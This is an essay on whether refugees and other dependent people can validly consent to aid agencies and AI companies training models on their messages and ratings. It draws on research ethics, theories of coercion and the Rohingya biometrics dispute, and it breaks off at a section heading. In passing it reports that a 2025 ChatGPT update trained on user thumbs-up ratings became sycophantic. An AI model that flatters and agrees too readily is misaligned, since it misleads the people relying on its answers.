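# Consent to AI data use by people who cannot afford to refuse help

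## What is being asked when a dependent person is asked for consent?

A person consents to AI data use when she agrees to let an organisation train or improve an AI system with her records, messages or opinions. Most people who dislike such a request can close the window and use something else. A dependent person can't, because she needs a good or service that the party asking for consent provides or controls, and she has no acceptable substitute. Refugees living on rations are in that position, as are many prisoners and patients in crisis. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about how much weight to give such people's consent. Now that aid agencies run chatbots, the same question comes up about training data.

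In the food-aid case, a hypothetical, Mariam has fled her home with two children and registers for food aid with the only agency working in her camp. She gives her name, the size of her family, a phone number and her fingerprints. The agency runs a chat assistant, and over the next weeks she asks it when the rice arrives, how to add a niece to her ration card, and what to do about her son's cough. One morning, in a message above the chat, the agency asks whether it may use her messages and her thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to train the model behind the assistant. An outside company supplies that model and will use the improved version for its other customers too. Mariam sees two buttons and nothing on the screen about her ration, and she presses yes.

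Most of Mariam's case has real counterparts, but the request to let the company train on her words and ratings is invented. The International Rescue Committee, a large aid organisation, has piloted AI agents in eight countries through its Signpost information service, and in some places they deal directly with the people it serves. In late 2024, when the pilot covered four countries and eleven languages, it used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). The World Food Programme attributes improvements in Mila, a chatbot for people in Libya, to its exchanges with users. Agencies have an obvious motive to use such tools. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, for example, receives thousands of emails a month from refugees and asylum-seekers.

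### What consent does

A doctor who examines a man for testicular cancer without his agreement seriously wrongs him, even if the examination is medically safe and good for him. If he agrees, she is doing her job, because his consent gives her a permission that she lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that many philosophers therefore speak of consent's moral "magic". The permission is narrow, though, because a person consents to an act under a particular description. Mariam has let the agency read her question about the cough in order to answer it, and that agreement doesn't cover training a model on the question.

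Valid consent is agreement that succeeds in giving permission. To give it, a person must be competent to decide, informed about what she is agreeing to, and free enough to refuse. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper about the information condition, starts from the premise that a competent person who agrees voluntarily must still understand what she is authorising. But volunteers in medical trials tend to overestimate how much the trial will help them because they mistake research for treatment, which bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Mariam could easily misread a message about "improving the assistant" in the same way and expect her own case to move faster.

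When dependent people are asked for consent, most problems arise because they don't feel free to refuse. An agency can fix a bad explanation by explaining again, but that doesn't help someone who understands the request and is afraid to turn it down.

Freedom comes in degrees, and valid consent requires more of it in some cases than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, which is based on medicine, the standard is roughly higher when an intervention is riskier, more private or more controversial, and when the person asking has a conflict of interest and little supervision. By that standard, sending a message about a sick child to a company with other customers to please requires much freer consent than giving a thumbs-up to an answer about opening hours, which requires very little freedom.

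The demand for voluntary consent grew out of experiments on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code*, which came from the trials of the physicians responsible, makes such consent "absolutely essential". Under it a subject must be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", without force, fraud, deceit, duress or over-reaching, and must be free to end the experiment if continuing comes to seem impossible. In 1979 a US national commission distinguished two kinds of pressure in *The Belmont Report*, which the Department of Health and Human Services still publishes as guidance on research ethics. The commission defined coercion as an overt and deliberate threat of harm, and undue influence as improper rewards or other improper pressure. One of its examples of undue influence is a threat to take away health services that the person has a right to anyway, though by the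 commission's own definition this looks more like coercion. It also acknowledged a dilemma about prisoners, since barring them from volunteering denies them a choice that other people have, while prison conditions may subtly push them into volunteering. And it warned researchers against choosing the poor, the very sick and the institutionalised merely because they are at hand and easy to manipulate, "given their dependent status", which a researcher can do without threatening anybody.

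### What a refusal would cost

How free Mariam was depends on what would have happened if she had pressed no.

In the harshest version, the agency would have stopped her food, as agencies have done to people who refused to give other kinds of data. In Bangladesh, UNHCR and the government required Rohingya refugees from Myanmar to give fingerprints and iris scans from the age of five, and 300 to 400 families who refused lost their rations and cooking fuel, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). UNHCR says biometrics prevent fraud and keep donors confident while money is short. In a statement in Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*, it adds that refugees may object, that staff review each objection, and that clinics, shelter and schooling stay open to people who refuse.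 Refugees dispute that clinics stay open to them. UNHCR's defence still depends on the claim that it needs this data to distribute food properly. An agency that cut rations over model training could hardly make that claim, because it can distribute food without training a model.

A refusal might also carry no penalty, but the person asked has no way of knowing that. "They said it was optional, then they took away our food," one of the Rohingya refugees, Afzol Mia, told a reporter for The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025). Anyone in the camp who has heard that story has reason to distrust the next button marked optional. A close parallel in medicine is a doctor who invites her own patient to join her study. If the patient fears that refusing will affect his care, and the fear is well founded or the doctor caused it, the norm is to treat his consent as invalid. Even if she did nothing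 to cause the fear, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, many people consider the consent involuntary, because the patient is uncertain and the doctor holds the power. So an agency may do nothing wrong and still collect consent given out of fear.

Suppose the agency dispels Mariam's fear, and she has watched her neighbours press no and collect their rice as usual. She is now free to refuse this request, but she still has no other provider and will need the same agency next month. She may come to need the assistant as well. The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) describes a Rohingya refugee who had wrongly lost her place on a food register and got it back within a day because a chatbot passed her problem to a human decision maker. It also describes an elderly refugee who couldn't update their biometrics and lost aid with no recourse. People won't readily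 give up a tool like that chatbot to protect their data. Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of an alternative can invalidate consent by itself, without any threat.

Sometimes nobody asks. The agency could put a line in its privacy notice and train on everything. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of online photographs without informing the people in them. In such a case there is no consent to assess. It would be a stretch to treat Mariam's continued use of the assistant as consent. A patient who holds out an arm for the needle consents without speaking because everyone knows what the gesture means, but typing a question about rice has no such meaning. The agency might have some other justification, since data protection law recognises legal bases besides consent, but it would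 have to say which.

### Three uses of her data

The agency uses some of Mariam's data to deliver the service. It can't set the size of her ration without knowing how many people she feeds. People can disagree about how much data the agency needs for this, as the Bangladesh dispute shows, but the data is at least used for the purpose she came for.

Training a model on her registration record or her messages is a secondary use, meaning a use for a purpose other than the one the agency collected the data for. It takes no effort from her, she may never notice it, and it mostly benefits later users and the company. Asking for her preferences is different because she has to judge answers, so that developers can use her judgement as a standard for what a good answer is. This raises a question of accuracy as well as permission, since she may rate the agency's assistant too favourably if she thinks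 the agency is watching.

Mariam's single button covered both her messages and her ratings. Pistilli and Trevelin explain that under the EU's data protection regulation, someone who relies on consent to use data for several purposes should get consent for each one.

Developers turn ratings into behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which in Mariam's case would run roughly like this:

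1. Developers start with a language model that can continue a text, and train it on example questions and answers until it reliably answers questions.
2. They collect preference data. Say the assistant shows Mariam two replies to "when can I collect rice?" One gives the day and the place in a single line. The other opens with sympathy and takes six lines to get there. She picks the short one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which takes in a question with an answer and puts out one number.
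3. The language model then writes many answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the wording of high-scoring answers becomes more likely.

Step 2 fits the reward model by reducing a total penalty over thousands of comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(a − b), where a is the model's score for the answer Mariam chose, b is its score for the one she rejected, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing the total therefore pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected answers down.

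Mariam's choice slightly affects the scores, and through them the answers that everyone else gets, including the company's customers in places she has never heard of. The process need not reproduce her click to have this effect.

Developers can use a thumbs-up as a reward even though it doesn't compare two answers. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed too readily. OpenAI's early assessment, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), was that this signal and several other changes may each have played a part, and that together they had weakened its primary reward signal. Ratings from ordinary users can therefore change a model's behaviour in ways that no single user asked for.

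How much anyone needs ratings from someone like Mariam also matters. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, and that in academic work AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, although leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. The company probably doesn't need her ratings. The agency has a stronger case for asking her, because a hired rater abroad is unlikely to know what a useful answer about ration cards in Mariam's camp looks like.

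### Why training is harder to agree to than a single use

When Mariam lets the agency text her about a distribution, she can understand the whole transaction, and she can end it by asking for the messages to stop. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people lose both abilities when their data is used to train an AI system, in three ways they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap.

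Scope concerns what she can foresee. A voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks can't anticipate everything a model of that voice might be used to say. Models also infer things people never disclosed. The American retailer Target used purchases of unscented products and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant, in one case before a teenager's father knew. A model might guess that Mariam is pregnant from a few questions about milk and clinic hours.

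People can knowingly agree to something open-ended, so Pistilli and Trevelin seem to go too far when they conclude that informed consent becomes impossible here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, US federal rules have since 2018 let people who give blood in one medical trial authorise its use in any future one. Mariam would have to understand that the uses are open and that somebody else will choose them. It is less clear whether anyone should make her such an offer. Bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket consent in ordinary medical care, and she is in a worse position than most patients to refuse.

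The temporality problem is harder to answer. A company can delete a file of messages, but what the model has learned from them is mixed with everything else in its parameters. Removing it generally means retraining the model without her data, which is very expensive. As a partial remedy, developers can divide the training data into separate shards, so that a deletion affects only part of the system. The French data protection authority also recommended in 2024 that developers who still hold their training data retrain periodically to honour deletion requests, where that isn't disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that either approach works well at scale. So if Mariam changes her mind before the training run, the agency can leave her data out, but if she changes it afterwards, there may be little anyone can do. Research ethics has treated the freedom to stop as part of consent since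 Nuremberg, so asking her for consent that becomes hard to withdraw within weeks is a different and larger request.

The autonomy trap is that by consenting now, a person may help build systems that narrow her choices later. The standard example is credit, where people hand over their financial histories and lenders then use models to sort them by risk and turn some of them away. An agency could likewise use a model trained on aid messages to sort new claims, including Mariam's next one, into credible and doubtful. This is the most speculative of the three worries, and a rule against using the model that way would address it better than any consent form could. But it is more serious for Mariam than for a bank customer, who can at least try another bank.

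The outside company makes all of this worse. The agency can promise Mariam that it will use her messages only for the assistant and delete them if she asks, but it can keep those promises only on its own systems. Once the company has trained on her data, it controls later uses. Mariam has never dealt with the company, and the office in the camp where she would complain can't undo what it has done.

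## Does having no acceptable alternative make consent invalid?

Suppose the agency had bluntly told Mariam to release her messages for training or leave the food list. She would press yes, but most people would say this gave no real permission. They might say that going hungry isn't an acceptable alternative, or that the agency is threatening to withhold food she has a right to. Which reason is correct hardly matters here, because both apply, but it matters a great deal when she has no right to the help or nobody has made a threat.

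### Choosing because nothing else is bearable

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti defends the best-known version of the first reason. She defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. The standard of acceptability is objective. Going without food, water or shelter is unacceptable, but a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily.

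Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two cases that Olsaretti uses to explain voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because she would die on the way. Wendy's city has a fence around it she could never cross, but she likes the city and doesn't want to leave. Olsaretti concludes that Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily, while Wendy is unfree but stays voluntarily.

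The two women differ in their reason for staying, which makes the definition awkward for anyone collecting consent. Two people in the ration queue may both press yes, one because she can't risk her rice and the other because she wants the assistant to improve and would have agreed anyway. Only the first choice is non-voluntary, but the agency's records show the same click for both.

Whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's beliefs too. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her. The gun is empty, so she could safely refuse, but she doesn't know that and her choice is still non-voluntary. An agency therefore has to make refusal harmless, and the people it asks have to know that it is.

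Colburn also proposes a limit. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning may feel that no alternative to jumping in is morally acceptable, but it would be odd to call the rescue non-voluntary. So Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose welfare she treats as her own, and only if nobody could reasonably expect her to bear it. The hunger of Mariam's children would count, but slower answers from a chatbot would not. In a reply, also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts the point about beliefs but holds that the moral character of the options can also matter. The two would therefore disagree about the pressure on Mariam if an agency told her that other families would suffer if she refused.

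The definition is about alternatives to the choice, not to the provider. In the original story, Mariam can press no and still collect her rice. If she knows this, she has an acceptable alternative to consenting, even though she has no other agency to turn to. Her dependence doesn't by itself make her yes non-voluntary, but it gives the agency the power to make refusal unbearable and gives her a reason to wonder whether it will.

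Olsaretti's approach has difficulty with a medical case described in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022). A patient has a cancer that will kill him unless he has surgery, and he agrees to it because the alternative is death. His consent is still valid, and the surgeon does not wrong him by operating. If having no acceptable alternative made consent invalid, surgeons would wrong such patients by operating on them.

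This seems to medical ethicists and philosophers to be a serious problem for anyone who equates valid consent with voluntary choice in Olsaretti's sense. Olsaretti can avoid it by distinguishing the two, since her main concern is when we may hold people responsible for the consequences of their choices. The patient could then permit the surgeon to operate without becoming responsible for a ruinous bill. Likewise, Mariam's consent might permit the agency to use her messages without entitling it to tell her, after a leak, that she had accepted the risk. This distinction still leaves open what would make her consent invalid.

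The surgery case also differs from Mariam's because the operation itself saves the patient, whereas training a model on her messages does not feed anyone. A closer parallel would be a surgeon who operates only on patients who release their scans to a software company. To judge that surgeon, we need to know which conditions a person may attach to help.

Peter Bornschein argues in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2022) that libertarians who adopted Olsaretti's definition would have to treat a contract as unenforceable whenever one party signed it for lack of an acceptable alternative. Very poor people could then make hardly any binding contracts, even with one another, which would make it harder for them to borrow and escape poverty. The Belmont commission had a similar worry about barring prisoners from research.

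The objection is weaker when the consent is to data use. A borrower whose consent is treated as invalid may lose the loan, but Mariam loses nothing if the agency declines to rely on her consent and still gives her food. Bornschein also points out that a job taken out of desperation doesn't bind a worker who can quit at any time. Mariam's consent is similar as long as she can withdraw it, but she can no longer do so once a company has trained on her messages.

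### Threatening to withhold what someone has a right to

The rival account starts from the difference between a threat and an offer. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, argued in his 1969 essay *Coercion* that a threat makes a person worse off than some baseline and an offer makes her better off. The baseline is hard to choose. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires.

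Aid agencies can face the same ambiguity. If an agency has demanded personal data for years, people come to expect it, and food in exchange for data starts to look like an ordinary offer. But it may always have been a threat when judged by what the agency ought to do rather than by what people expect.

Alan Wertheimer, a philosopher who wrote on coercion and research ethics, used the moral baseline. On his account, as Steel and Wendler state it, A coerces B when A threatens to deprive B of something to which B has a moral or legal right unless B does something for A. This correctly implies that a surgeon who proposes a cancer operation isn't coercing the patient, because nobody has a right to survive cancer without one. A robber with a gun does coerce the victim, because he threatens to take a life that the victim has a right to keep.

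The account also explains why a sensible decision can fail as consent. Hyams (2011) argues in *When Consent Doesn't Work* that someone with poor options is no more likely than anyone else to choose badly among them, so protecting people from their own mistakes can't be the reason to discount agreement under pressure. Trading a chat log for a month of rice would be an excellent decision. If Mariam's yes is invalid, the reason must be something other than her judgement, and Hyams looks for it in actual or threatened violations of rights.

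Steel and Wendler illustrate the account with two dinners. At a charity that serves government-funded meals to poor people, a volunteer tells an eligible man that he can eat only if he brings a bottle of wine. In the second case, a host offers to cook dinner for an acquaintance on the same condition. Both guests can either bring wine and eat or go without the dinner. Only the volunteer coerces anyone, because the man at the charity has a right to his meal without bringing wine, while the acquaintance has no right to the host's dinner.

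This explanation does not depend on how hungry the guest is. A starving acquaintance would have fewer acceptable alternatives than a well-fed one, but on Wertheimer's account the host would coerce him only if he owed him a meal. Many people will think that a host does owe a starving man a meal, which would explain why demanding wine from him seems so ugly. Someone who denies that duty would have to explain what is wrong with the demand without calling it coercion.

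Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, rejects this way of thinking about voluntariness, criticising Nozick for building rights into the definition of voluntary choice. One awkward result of that definition is that a lawfully convicted prisoner seems to stay in his cell voluntarily, since nobody violates his rights by locking the door. A defender of Wertheimer can reply that his account is only about when consent gives permission. A man may have no choice about being in prison and still give valid consent to the prison dentist. The reply seems right, but the account then depends on a separate theory of entitlements to settle any disputed case.

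### The dispute over leftover samples

Medical researchers have had to decide whether they may admit patients to a trial only if the patients let them store blood or tissue left over from it for future research, including research unrelated to the trial. This case closely resembles Mariam's because the material already exists, giving it up takes no effort, nobody can list the future uses, and the patient came for something else.

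Steel and Wendler argue that researchers may often require more of participants than a trial needs to answer its scientific questions. They begin with requirements that almost everyone finds acceptable. Researchers make people remove wedding rings before an MRI scan even when the ring wouldn't spoil the data. They make people who have been given a psychoactive drug wait at the clinic until it wears off. They also run trials at a few sites on fixed mornings, because keeping fifty sites open around the clock would waste money that other studies could use.

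Steel and Wendler therefore propose that a condition is appropriate if it promotes the ethical requirements on research as a whole. They borrow a list of these requirements: social value, scientific validity, fair selection of subjects, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, independent review, informed consent and respect for participants. Stored samples add social value by making later studies possible. They argue that the extra risk is tiny, since hundreds of millions of people have given specimens for research without reports of moderate or serious harm, and that nobody has a right to a trial that forgoes easily obtained social value. So a researcher who insists on the samples is in the same position as the host, and the insistence isn't coercive. They conclude that researchers ought to insist on the samples in many trials.

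They allow some exceptions. Participants should be able to opt out of sensitive uses such as research on human cloning. Researchers should also try to accommodate people like the Yanomami, whose practices for the remains of the dead conflict with keeping samples, unless the study needs a sample from everyone.

The US Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research for the federal health department, ruled the other way. It held that researchers can't require participants to release leftover samples for unspecified future research when a trial offers them a prospect of clinical benefit. The office reasoned that this condition is coercive because patients have a right to join such a trial without it. The ruling binds institutions, and the review board for the National Institutes of Health's own research changed its rules to comply. The board still allows the requirement in studies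 that offer participants no medical benefit, such as studies of healthy volunteers.

Both sides accept Wertheimer's definition and disagree about what patients have a right to. Steel and Wendler make a good case that the office can't derive a right to avoid the condition from scientific necessity. But their own argument gives someone who already believes in that right little reason to change her mind. They say that participants have no right to avoid the condition because it fits the requirements of research ethics, and one of those requirements is voluntary consent. They then say that consent under the condition is voluntary because participants have no right to avoid it.

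American guidance has mostly favored letting participants choose whether to share their data, though not always on the grounds that requiring them to share is coercive. NIH's *Informed Consent for Secondary Research with Data and Biospecimens* (2022), which is optional for researchers, recommends offering a choice in general, and especially when a study might benefit the participant. It warns of "undue influence" when a patient agrees to sharing only because she feels she must in order to join. This warning would apply even to a patient with no right to a place in the trial, so it is closer to Olsaretti's concern than to Wertheimer's.

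The University of Utah IRB's *Regulatory Guidance on Optional Data and Biospecimen Use* adds a legal reason from the US health privacy rules. A study can require patients to authorise the use of health information it needs, but they must separately and actively opt in to storage for unrelated future research. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA and OHRP Issue Draft Guidance on Including Biopsies in Clinical Trials* (2025), draft guidance issued by the two federal bodies in January 2025 would similarly make a biopsy, a riskier procedure, optional when its only purpose is to supply tissue for unspecified future research. The draft concerns taking new tissue, and McDermott's *FDA, OHRP Issue Guidance on Tissue Biopsies in Clinical Trials* notes that it doesn't apply to blood, urine or saliva.

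The practical stakes depend on how many people would refuse. Steel and Wendler cite data suggesting that between 4% and 40% of people would decline to have their leftover samples used in unspecified research. They infer that asking is good enough when researchers need samples from only half the participants, but that a requirement becomes tempting when they need nearly everyone. If Mariam's agency served 10,000 people and 40% refused, it would still have messages from 6,000, and it would need an unusual reason to insist on the rest. If the agency instead required consent and everyone agreed in order to keep their place, as many as four in ten might be people who would otherwise have refused. Refugees' decisions about chat messages could differ a good deal from patients' decisions about blood samples.

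A reader can accept Steel and Wendler's argument about samples without extending it to Mariam. Trials exist to produce knowledge for future patients, so a condition that produces more of it serves that purpose. Food distribution exists to feed people, and a condition about data use doesn't serve that purpose in the same way. Steel and Wendler also cite a safety record for stored specimens, and there is no comparable record for a question about a child's cough held by a company with other customers.

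### Does anyone owe the help?

Suppose that governments fund Mariam's rations and that she meets the agency's published rules for who qualifies. Her position is then almost identical to that of the man at the charity dinner, and the agency would be coercing her if it demanded her messages.

This conclusion doesn't depend on a human right to food. Someone could think that rich countries have no duty to feed refugees abroad and still accept that, once those countries have paid an agency to feed everyone who qualifies, the agency can't make its own demands in exchange for the food.

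The agency might try to get round this by writing the release of messages into the eligibility rules. Steel and Wendler similarly argue that writing a requirement to wash the researchers' cars into a trial's protocol wouldn't make car-washing a legitimate part of the study. A condition has to serve the programme's purpose. Information about family size plainly serves food distribution. UNHCR and the Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh disagree about whether iris scans do. Training a commercial model serves food distribution only remotely, at best.

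A refugee who reaches a country bound by the Refugee Convention has a legal right not to be sent back to persecution. Officials who would hear her claim only if she released the interview transcript for AI training would be threatening that right. But no refugee has a legal right to resettlement in a third country, so a government that picks a few people from a long list looks more like the host. Similarly, a hospital with a duty to treat emergencies can't require patients to give up their data in exchange for treatment, but a patient who wants an experimental drug usually has no right to a place in the trial.

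Mariam's assistant may be the hardest case. The agency owes her rice, but it probably didn't owe her a chatbot. If it left her rations alone and made training on her data a condition of using the assistant, then on Wertheimer's account this would be an offer she could accept or refuse. But if the agency then closes its help desk, the chatbot becomes the only way to correct a mistake on the food register. Access to it is then part of access to the food, and the agency can no longer treat it as an extra. An organisation can therefore make an acceptable condition coercive by removing the alternatives, even if the consent form stays the same.

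People will go on disagreeing about what refugees have a right to, and on Wertheimer's account they will therefore disagree about whether consent is valid. But the possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the agency wrongly assumes that it owes nothing, it takes data without valid permission and may be unable to undo the training. If it wrongly assumes that it owes the help unconditionally, it loses the data of those who refuse, and later users may get worse answers. Where most people would agree to share their data anyway, this is the smaller loss, so an agency in doubt should feed people first and ask for their data separately.

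### Fear when nobody has made a threat

Wertheimer's definition requires a threat, and in the original story the agency makes none. Mariam may still press yes because of what she has heard about Bangladesh. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, argues that her consent can then be invalid even if the agency would never have cut her rations. Under Dougherty's "Subjective Principle", her consent is invalid if she believes there is at least some chance that refusing would bring a penalty, the penalty would be illegitimate (it would wrong her), and this belief causes her to consent.

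Dougherty reasons that consent matters as an exercise of free will, and that an imagined penalty can constrain the will as much as a real one. Someone made to dance at gunpoint is under the same compulsion whether or not the gun is loaded.

The principle applies even when the person receiving consent did nothing to cause the fear. For example, Ally lets her new roommate Leo borrow her bread machine, but explains in an email that she is agreeing only because people in her last apartment bullied her when she refused. Although Leo has behaved perfectly and can't reassure Ally because she is away at a retreat where he can't reach her, he still lacks valid permission to use the machine.

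The agency faces much the same problem with Mariam's food. If she is entitled to it, taking it away would wrong her. Even if she isn't, the agency would wrong her by punishing a refusal after telling her the request was optional. That promise makes the penalty illegitimate whether or not she has a right to aid, so Dougherty's principle can apply even where there is no coercion on Wertheimer's account.

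Legitimate penalties don't invalidate consent. A coach may threaten to cut a player who refuses a steroids test, and the player's consent to the test is valid even if he wrongly thinks the coach has no authority to cut him. If an agency can't set a ration without knowing a family's size, fear of going without doesn't invalidate a mother's agreement to state it. Fear also doesn't invalidate consent if it makes no difference to the decision. If Mariam worries about her food but agrees because she wants the assistant to improve, her consent is valid.

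Dougherty concedes that the principle is hard on people who act in good faith, because they may do everything right and still receive consent that gives them no permission. The answer is to separate permission from blame. A guest who leaves a party in someone else's identical coat has infringed the owner's property right, but he is blameless if he couldn't have known. He still has to go to the trouble of returning it.

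The comparison is uncomfortable for an AI developer, which may be unable to return what it has learned from a frightened person's messages. An agency in a refugee camp can't easily plead innocence either. Leo had no reason to suspect Ally's fear until she told him about it, whereas an agency that knows what happened in Bangladesh has reason to expect such fear before it asks anyone. If 10,000 people press yes and one in fifty does so out of fear of an illegitimate penalty, 200 of those permissions are invalid and the agency can't tell which ones.

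Even a generous offer can make someone fear retaliation for refusing. In another of Dougherty's cases, a boss offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex and does not intend to punish a refusal. The employee may reasonably infer that a boss willing to break the rules in this way would also retaliate. An agency's offer of phone credit for chat logs is far more innocent, but a person who depends on the agency for food may still wonder what will happen if they refuse.

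### Inducements and unfair bargains

An agency that withholds rice unless Mariam shares her messages coerces her if she has a right to the rice. Suppose instead that the agency guarantees everyone's normal ration and offers Mariam three extra months of food for her full message history, including what she wrote about her son's illness. The agency isn't threatening her, but its offer may be an undue inducement, which is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to overlook or discount a serious risk.

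Research rules don't forbid incentives as such. *IRB FAQs*, from Commonwealth University's review board, says that incentives may be acceptable if they don't unduly influence the decision to take part, and that the board should know who the subjects are, what the researchers are offering and under what conditions. Who the subjects are matters because a bag of rice that is trivial in one place can provide several weeks of security in another.

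However, need alone doesn't show that an inducement is undue. Hyams's point about judgement applies here too, because Mariam may understand the risk to her privacy and rationally prefer the food. If so, a reviewer who forbids the offer leaves her poorer without correcting any mistake. The case for forbidding it is much stronger when the possible harm is grave and hard to picture in advance, for example if the messages could reveal where a persecuted family is hiding.

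Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's need, and it can happen even when the person understands the deal, agrees to it and gains from it. In a case from a debate that Bornschein recounts, you are lost in a desert, and a stranger who knows the way lets you follow him out. You have no alternative, but he does you no injustice. Olsaretti changes the case so that the stranger will let you follow only if you sign a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for the next ten years. You still have no alternative, and signing still saves your life, but the terms are now grossly unfair.

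Olsaretti's own explanation is that the guide with the contract intentionally and avoidably contributes to your being forced. A defender of the guide could reply that you were in danger before he made his offer. But even if he doesn't contribute to the force, he is unfairly using your danger to extract ten years of labour. If he had a duty to show you the way for free, he is also coercing you.

Wertheimer discussed at length a well-known puzzle about this sort of exploitation. A company may decline to build an assistant for refugees at all, so it is unclear why building one on hard terms that still leave them better off would be worse. A defender of the company will say that a small benefit is better than none. I think the best reply is that fairness governs how people divide the gains from a deal they have chosen to make, even if they were free to avoid it. Few people would excuse the guide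 just because he could have walked past.

Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what a competitive market would produce, where the buyer couldn't profit from the seller having nobody else to deal with. Such a market exists for preference data, because developers pay professional raters. If Mariam spends an hour comparing answers for nothing while a contractor earns a wage for the same work, she has a strong complaint. Her complaint would be weak if she had given only a single thumbs-up, which is worth almost nothing to anyone.

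Coercion and exploitation also call for different remedies. An organisation that coerced people into handing over data has no permission to use it, and paying them well afterwards doesn't change that. If people agreed freely but on unfair terms, their permission may still be valid, and the organisation owes them better terms, such as pay or a bar on commercial reuse. The case against the organisation is stronger if it also created their need for help. As Hyams observes, if I push you down a hole and you promise me a million pounds for a rope, that promise hardly seems to bind you.

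## Can a company rely on consent if someone else caused the need?

Suppose a war drove Mariam from home, and the company that supplies the model behind her assistant had nothing to do with the war and has never run a camp. The company can truthfully say that it didn't cause her need. It might argue that her need is a misfortune, like a drought, and that her consent counts as much as anyone else's. This argument is sometimes right. Philosophers call this problem third-party coercion, where a person agrees to deal with one party because of pressure from another.

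### Paying the robber and paying the guard

*Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2024) sets out the puzzle with three cases. In Coercion, Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy up unless Goodguy pays him, and Goodguy pays. In Bystander, Badguy makes the same threat but demands that Goodguy pay somebody else, who knows nothing about the threat. In Bodyguard, Badguy simply threatens to beat Goodguy up, and Goodguy hires a guard.

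Badguy's threat causes the payment in every case. But Badguy gets no right to the money in Coercion, while the guard clearly earns his fee. Enoch is less sure about Bystander and puts him closer to the guard. These verdicts are puzzling if consent is simply valid or invalid, whoever receives it. For example, someone who isn't competent to consent hasn't consented to anything, no matter who asked. If a threat invalidated consent in the same way, it would also invalidate Goodguy's contract with the guard, and people under threat couldn't buy protection.

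One possible answer is that consent can be valid towards one person and invalid towards another. Enoch thinks this is on the right track but mostly restates the problem. Suppose Badguy texts Goodguy an order to pay "that anonymous guy standing over there". Goodguy agrees to the same thing whoever the man turns out to be. If the man is Badguy, he can't keep the money, but if he is an innocent stranger, perhaps he can. The difference must therefore come from the relationship between Goodguy and the recipient, and we still need to know what about that relationship matters.

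### Consenting to one thing rather than another

Enoch's answer is that people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't spell out the comparison. A customer in a café agrees to pay and get coffee rather than keep her money and stay thirsty. A man with toothache wants to see the dentist rather than go on suffering, but he would much prefer never to have had the toothache. The account deals with Goodguy in three steps:

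1. Spell out the comparisons. Goodguy agrees to pay rather than be beaten. He has never agreed to pay rather than keep his money and be left alone.
2. Ask what he is entitled to, and from whom. He has a right against Badguy to keep his money and be left alone. He has no right against the guard that Badguy leave him alone.
3. Let the entitlement pick the comparison that counts. Between Goodguy and Badguy, the question is whether Goodguy agreed to pay rather than be left alone, and he didn't. Between Goodguy and the guard, the threat is part of the circumstances, like an approaching storm, so the question is whether he agreed to pay rather than go unprotected, and he did.

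The guard therefore keeps his fee. Goodguy can still sue Badguy for the cost, and Badguy can't defend himself by pointing out that Goodguy hired the guard willingly.

Step 2 adds to the rights-based account of coercion the question of who owes the person the missing option. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) describes a case that shows why this is needed. Bully will smash Victim's vase unless a bystander smashes Victim's teapot. The bystander can't stop him, and Victim asks the bystander to smash the teapot. Victim is entitled to keep both, but the bystander doesn't wrong her by doing as she asks. So consent can be valid even when someone has taken away an option that the person had a right to.

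If the agency guarantees Mariam's rations, she is agreeing to share her messages when she could keep them private, but she can't choose to live at home in peace. The armies owe her that choice. A software company on another continent normally doesn't, so it can treat the war as the guard treats the threat. Her consent can then give the company permission, but it doesn't excuse what the armies did.

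*Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2014) describes a case that causes trouble for this account. A coercer forces Victim to give $500 to a man who knows nothing about the threat, and the man puts the cash in his mattress. Victim escapes and asks for it back. He ought to return it, and the obvious explanation is that she never validly gave it to him. Enoch agrees that he should return it but maintains that the consent was valid, and compares him to someone who finds a stash of money and later learns whose it is. The comparison doesn't help much, because found money still belongs to its owner, whereas valid consent was supposed to make the $500 the recipient's.

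### When the recipient knows

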